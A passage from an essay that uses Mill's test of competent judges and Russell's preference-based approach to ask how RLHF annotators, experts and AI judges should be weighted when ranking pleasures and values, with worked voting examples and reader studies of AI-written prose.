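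Experience doesn't always make people reliable judges, either. Russell describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a second trial, they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds at 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Most chose to repeat the longer trial. Kahneman's explanation is that people remember the worst moment and the last moment, and mostly ignore how long an experience lasted.

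Everyone in the experiment had tried both options, and the majority chose the one with more discomfort. If that was a mistake, as Kahneman says, then having tried both is not enough to make someone a reliable judge. Russell is less sure it was a mistake. He points out that people don't have to value an experience by adding up its moments. Someone might prefer five moments worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five moments worth 10 each, although the totals are 40 and 50. On that view, each participant's choice would be valid, but only for that participant.

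### Changing what people want

One bite of durian may be enough to tell you whether you like it, but learning to love poetry can take years and may change what the reader wants. Russell distinguishes between finding out what you already preferred and coming to prefer something else, and he finds the second much harder to justify. If Harriet prefers A to B, why would she agree to an experience that she knows will make her prefer B? She would then choose B, which she doesn't want now. Anyone who urges a contented card player to become a reader of poetry is asking the player to agree to this kind of change.

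Machines make the problem worse, because they can satisfy people's preferences by making those preferences easier to satisfy. Russell thinks social media algorithms already do this. He doesn't think a ban on influence would work, since any useful machine will change its user a little. He tentatively suggests that machines learn which ways of being changed are acceptable to people.

Russell is most interested in processes he calls preference-neutral, which nobody expects to push a person's preferences in any particular direction. His examples are traveling widely, joining a community that explores many moral traditions, and spending time alone thinking about life. He is wary of "nudges", which steer people towards better choices without forbidding the others, because each one assumes a particular idea of a better life.

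Mill's test reappears most clearly here. Someone who has traveled, argued and reflected will know many more pleasures than before, and Russell says people may end up with "better" preferences this way. The quotation marks are his, and he doesn't say what makes the preferences better. He accepts that some people will deny these processes are neutral, and they have a point, because a lively intellectual community tends to favor poetry over push-pin. But Russell would let each person keep the preferences they end up with, without putting them to a vote.

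In chapter 10, Russell himself goes further. He fears that people will leave so much to machines that they lose the skills to run their own civilization, and he calls for a cultural movement towards autonomy and ability and away from self-indulgence. Mill would have liked this ranking. Russell admits that the movement would mean engineering human preferences on a global scale, which he had said at the end of chapter 9 should proceed only with "extreme caution". He proposes a change in culture rather than a term in a machine's objective, although he says we might need superintelligent machines to help bring that change about.

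Three years later, in *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) still lists the preferences of "evil individuals" as a research problem. He also asks whether a machine should serve a person as they are in 2022, as they will be in 2035, or some average over time.

### Tasioulas's objection

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that Russell leaves out the main task of ethics, reflecting on "what our preferences should be". Preferences may be racist or sexist, rest on false information, or be adaptations to oppression, so they cannot be the final measure of value. He also asks what would stop a machine that adds up preferences from feeding a few Christians to the lions if enough Romans wanted to watch. He notes that Russell does raise the question of what we should want, but only in the last few pages of *Human Compatible*.

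Russell can answer part of this by discounting the Romans' pleasure in other people's suffering, and Harsanyi's informed preferences deal with false information. But Russell also cites gladiators as something that sensible people today would not want to emulate, and his principles require machines to serve whatever preferences people have at the time. He says that moral standards change as civilization "progresses—or drifts, if you prefer". If we can't tell progress from drift, we can't say that the Romans had worse preferences than we do.

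Russell's best reply is that someone can believe some preferences are better than others without wanting to build the ranking into a machine. People can keep arguing about what is worth wanting, and the machine can adjust as they change their minds. In an endnote, he considers whether people in 2019 should fix their preferences in machines that will still be running in 2099. He compares this to writing a constitution that nobody may amend, and says that the people of 2099 should be able to overrule it, since they will live with the results. A ranking of pleasures built into machines today would raise the same problem.

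Russell has also answered the charge that a single system can't respect different values. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes him as saying that a machine that maximizes everyone's total utility already does. Its actions will reflect American values when they affect only Americans, and Chinese values when they affect only Chinese people. But Russell adds that if someone's religion required killing you, your right to life would always win. That limit on the belief's weight looks like a judgment about what people may want rather than a result he got by adding up preferences.

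Tasioulas would not want developers to do the ranking, either. He complains that corporate, bureaucratic and political elites already decide which values go into AI, with little democratic control, and he wants citizens to take part. His objection is therefore a good reason for public argument about what people should want, but not for a company to multiply the weight of preferences for poetry by ten.

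Russell has no good answer on adaptive preferences. Someone may have had so few opportunities that she no longer wants any, much like Mill's young people whose nobler feelings died from disuse. She may have all the facts, be calm, and say that she accepts how her preferences formed. A machine that relied only on her preferences would have no basis for correcting them. It would have to consult people who still had what she had lost in order to detect the loss.

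## Who could judge, and what happens when experts and others disagree

Suppose a developer asks people who enjoy both poetry and cards which pleasure is better, and most of them say poetry. If poetry was already better before they answered, the judges could have been wrong, and the developer should look for the most reliable ones. But the question may have had no answer until they gave one, and then the developer has to explain what gives these people the right to decide for everyone else.

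Mill calls the judges' verdict final, which fits either reading. Crisp (1997), in *Mill on Utilitarianism*, argues that the verdict is only evidence. Mill compares judging pleasures to judging pains, and saying that a pain is sharp doesn't make it sharp. Mill also expects the judges to disagree sometimes, which implies that some of them can be mistaken. On Crisp's reading, we should go with the majority simply because it is more likely to be right.

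A majority is more likely to be right than a single judge only if each judge is right more than half the time. If eleven judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. That falls to about 25% if each judge is right only 40% of the time.

### Three jobs for an annotator

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, raises the same question about annotators, the people whose choices train AI, and distinguishes three roles they might have. Under extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. Under evidence, annotators help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. Under authority, annotators decide on the public's behalf, and the designers have a reason to comply even when they think the decision is wrong.

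| Role | Whom to choose | Should annotators agree? | How to combine their choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Yes, with the designers and each other | Usually a majority vote, treating dissent as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Yes, with each other | Usually a majority vote |
| Evidence about a community's views | Usually a representative sample | Not necessarily | The percentage choosing each answer |
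| Authority | A random or representative sample | Not necessarily | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne finds all three in practice. The InstructGPT paper says the researchers were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. A method called jury learning requires the developer to specify which groups should decide, and in what proportions.

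On Crisp's reading, Mill's judges give evidence about a fact. On the other reading, their verdict settles the matter, which looks like authority but fits Coyne's account of authority badly. Coyne's annotators get their authority from being a random or representative sample and from the designers' agreement to be bound by them. Mill picks judges for their experience and capacity for enjoyment, which probably makes them unrepresentative. The second reading therefore needs some other reason why the rest of us should accept their verdict.

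According to Coyne, the right role for annotators depends on the question. Whether a drug dose is correct is a matter of fact, so annotators should give evidence. When reasonable people keep disagreeing and nothing independent could show who is right, annotators' answers shouldn't be treated as evidence, and the designers must either decide for themselves or hand the decision to people with authority. So a developer who wants to give competent judges extra weight has to believe that there is a fact about which pleasure is better, whereas Harsanyi's preference autonomy doesn't depend on such a fact.

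### Eight votes against two

Suppose that eight lay annotators choose answer A and two experts choose answer B. With equal weights, the reward model that best fits these votes scores A above B by ln(8/2), or about 1.39. If each expert's vote counts five times, B has ten votes to A's eight and leads by ln(10/8), or about 0.22. The answers tie when each expert's vote counts four times, and B leads at any higher weight.

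Under extension, the weight helps only to predict what the designers would say, and they can overrule all ten annotators. If the annotators are a sample of the community, the designers should record that 80% chose A and give each expert a weight of one. Under authority, experts also get no extra votes for their expertise, although Coyne allows that fairness might justify extra weight for a minority group whose preferences differ sharply from the majority's.

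That leaves evidence about a fact, where the weight should depend on how reliable each annotator is. Suppose a lay annotator picks the better answer 60% of the time and an expert 90% of the time, that they err independently, and that A and B were equally likely to be better before anyone voted. Each lay vote then multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each expert vote by 0.9/0.1, or 9:

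Eight lay votes for A: 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6
Two expert votes for B: 9² = 81

The odds favor B by 81 to 25.6, so the probability that B is the better answer is about 76%. Each expert counts for about 5.4 lay annotators. A weight of exactly four would be correct if the experts were right about 84% of the time.

If both experts learned their taste from the same teacher and always agree, the second expert's vote adds no information. A then wins by 25.6 to 9, provided the lay annotators judged independently.

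A developer can estimate these rates for drug doses by checking annotators' past answers against the correct ones, but for pleasures there are no known correct answers to check against. If the developer instead measures experts' reliability by how often they agree with each other, experts who agree will look reliable even if they are wrong.

### Trained readers and everyone else

Literature is a natural place to look for competent judges, since Mill ranked the pleasures of imagination among the higher ones and universities train people in literature. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (October 2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon compared trained readers with others. Three AI models and writers from leading American creative-writing programs wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie.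 Companies have long since replaced the models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with better ones.

Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. They judged which was better written and, in separate comparisons, which was closer to the author's style. Twenty-eight readers had creative-writing training, and the other 516 were college-educated people. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

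When the models had only instructions and sample passages, the two groups disagreed about quality. The odds ratio for AI writing was 0.13 among the trained readers and 1.82 among the others. A ratio above 1 means that readers favored the AI. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of individual authors. After that, both groups favored the AI, with odds ratios of 1.87 and 5.42. The trained readers chose the AI passage about 58% of the time and the others about 70%. The gap between the groups had narrowed but was still statistically significant.

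*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026) compared human and AI passages using 28 experts and 131 lay judges. Three experts and five lay judges assessed each pair of passages, and a majority vote determined each group's preference. When the AI was only prompted, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs and the lay judges in 44.0%. After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs and the lay judges in 68.9%, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

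With only 90 pairs, a difference of about seven points could easily be chance, so this result doesn't contradict the larger study. It isn't an independent confirmation either, because both papers report the same figures for agreement among the experts and so probably use the same expert judgments.

The experts' agreement with each other is the best evidence that their training taught them something. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.41 on the quality of the prompted passages and 0.67 on the fine-tuned ones. The other readers in the October study scored 0.08 and 0.12. But people who had learned the same conventions in the same kind of classroom would also agree with each other. Nearly all the experts came from creative-writing programs, and all were between 25 and 35 years old and lived in the United States.

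The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay judges liked passages that flowed and were easy to follow, while experts pointed to the narrator's voice, the imagery and the characters' inner lives. One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. Perhaps that judge can't enjoy Wallace and so fails Mill's second condition. But the condition applies to the experts too, and the researchers didn't test whether they could still enjoy a plain, easy story. In a later interview, one expert worried that they had chosen what was easier to read over something more unusual.

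More importantly, the researchers asked which passage was better written, not which was more worth reading for pleasure, and a reader can admire a passage without enjoying it. So the experiments show that trained readers share a taste, but not whether their pleasure is a better one. A developer could use that taste to train a model to write the kind of prose the experts admire. Giving the experts enough weight would reverse what the model learned from the prompted passages, but with the fine-tuned ones it would change only the size of the AI's lead.

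### Asking which value is wiser

A developer who gives experts more weight must first choose the experts. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to avoid this choice by asking people which of two values is wiser and using the answers to decide whose values to follow.

Each participant picked a difficult question someone might ask a chatbot, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what they would pay attention to in answering, and why it mattered to them. Someone might begin with a slogan about abortion and end up describing ways to help the girl find people with more life experience to talk to. GPT-4 wrote up the result as a "values card".

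Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moved from one participant's value to another's, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. When most of them said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. They called the network a moral graph. They found the leading values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then the votes for A over B also raise D's score.

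The researchers call one value wiser than another in a given situation if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because it clarifies what was important in the other or balances it with something else that matters. Mill could have used a definition like this to tell people who had outgrown poetry from people who had lost the capacity for it. Someone who had only lost the capacity would struggle to say what their new value keeps of the old one.

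In the trial, a representative sample of 500 Americans produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. Of these participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position. The researchers also looked for signs that expertise rises in the rankings. In 60 interviews about the abortion question, participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and they most often expressed a value called "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, this value rose in the PageRank ordering but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one scenario.

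A more serious problem is that GPT-4 wrote every story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by showing other participants an equally convincing story in which the person moves the opposite way. Most participants also hadn't been through the changes they judged, so they were assessing an explanation of why one value improves on another rather than comparing two things they had enjoyed, as Mill's judges do.

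In *Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made the moral graph part of a larger program. They want AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values, not only which option someone prefers. They argue that a bare ranking makes society's rejection of slavery look like an arbitrary change of taste. Thick models are a possible answer to Russell's difficulty in telling progress from drift, since a new value counts as progress if it corrects an error or omission in the old one.

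Edelman and colleagues also suggest that moral graphs could guide AI representatives that negotiate for citizens when events move too fast for a vote. But their evidence for the graph is still the trial with 500 Americans. They call thick models "still mostly theoretical" and leave open whether the method would work with larger and more varied populations.

### Nobody has lived both lives

However the developer finds the judges, they may not know both kinds of pleasure equally well. Crisp quotes Alan Ryan's objection that a philosopher who is only a "half-hearted sensualist" can't estimate the attractions of debauchery, and that a sensualist leafing through Hume can't estimate the pleasures of philosophy. Crisp replies that many philosophers he knows are perfectly good at enjoying physical pleasures, though he suspects Mill was not.

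Crisp adds a condition that Mill leaves out: a judge must enjoy each pleasure in the right way. Someone who likes reading Hegel only because it reminds them of a beautiful lecturer would not qualify as a judge of Hegel. This is sensible, but every such condition shrinks the pool of judges and gives whoever applies it another chance to exclude people who disagree.

The objection is stronger when Mill compares whole lives, because each of us gets only one. Crisp answers that humans eat, drink, sleep and play, so we have a better idea of a pig's life than a pig has of ours. This works for the pig because a human life includes most of what a pig does, but it doesn't work for a monk and a mother of five, whose lives have much less in common. Annotators have an easier job, since many people have enjoyed both working out a proof and being spared the work. Annotators could be competent to compare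 two answers to a geometry question without being competent to say whether a life of study is better than a life of ease.

### Extra votes for the educated

Judges may also mistake the habits of their class or culture for quality. Mill's politics make this worry hard to dismiss. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, also from 1861, he argued for extending the vote to women and the working class, but wanted better-educated people to have more than one vote each.

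In *What justifies electoral voice?*, Turner identifies three arguments for this plan. The first is that extra votes would stop a working-class majority from passing laws in its own interest at the expense of property owners. The second is that they would show that society values intellectual excellence. The third is that educated people's opinions are more often right, so they should count for more, each "counted at its worth". The third argument is the same as the case for giving expert annotators a weight of five.

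Turner points out that the plan would have served the interests of the propertied class as well as what Mill regarded as truth and justice. An educated Victorian who voted against a property tax might have been wise or just protecting an income, and the extra votes would have counted either way. Mill thought that being denied a vote was an insult, but that only a fool would be offended by having fewer votes than someone more competent. The philosopher David Brink asks why anyone should care so much about being branded a nobody and not at all about being branded "a lesser somebody".

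Crisp replies to the charge of elitism that what matters is whether Mill's view is true, and that Mill doesn't want to force anyone to read philosophy. The second point is less reassuring when a company builds the ranking into a chatbot, because users get the result whether or not they accept the judges. A developer could give a better reply by testing for the bias with people from different classes and countries who have enjoyed both kinds of pleasure. If they still agreed, class would be a much less likely explanation. The trained readers in the writing studies were too alike for this test.

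Turner also suggests a way to make sense of Mill's plan. Voters express an opinion about what the government should do, which takes competence, and they also tell Parliament how things look from their position, which takes none. Everyone should therefore have at least one vote, and competent people may have more. Similarly, a mathematician's opinion should count for more on whether a proof is correct, but not on how the student feels. Coyne recommends a similar division for AI, with different annotators rating different qualities, though someone still has to decide how much each rating counts.

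This doesn't tell us whether the worth of a pleasure is a matter for competent judges, as Mill holds, or for each person to decide, as Russell does. A company that sides with Mill could also use its judges to deflect blame. Coyne warns that designers may present a decision as the work of independent experts or the public while keeping control of it, so that they seem less responsible for the harm it does.

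### A judge that has enjoyed neither pleasure

Developers increasingly use AI models in place of annotators. According to Coyne, early studies found that on benchmarks this works about as well as human feedback, or better, and costs much less. But a language model may never have enjoyed a poem or a drink. If so, it fails both of Mill's conditions, however intelligent it is.

One reply is that the model can pass on what competent judges have written. Coyne suggests that when a model applies a word like "harmful", its training text provides a kind of evidence about what people mean by it. The same text contains many reports from people who have known both poetry and drink. However, these people are not a fair sample. Those who love poetry are much more likely to write about their pleasures than those who love an afternoon nap, so a model that ranked reading above napping might do so only because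 readers write more.

The model could instead apply a ranking that people have already made. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Coyne also discusses, a representative group of people chooses the principles and a model uses them to judge answers. The model then needs no pleasures of its own, but it still has to work out what people meant by the principles. For example, it may have to decide whether a finished proof or a hint better serves "the student's deeper enjoyment".
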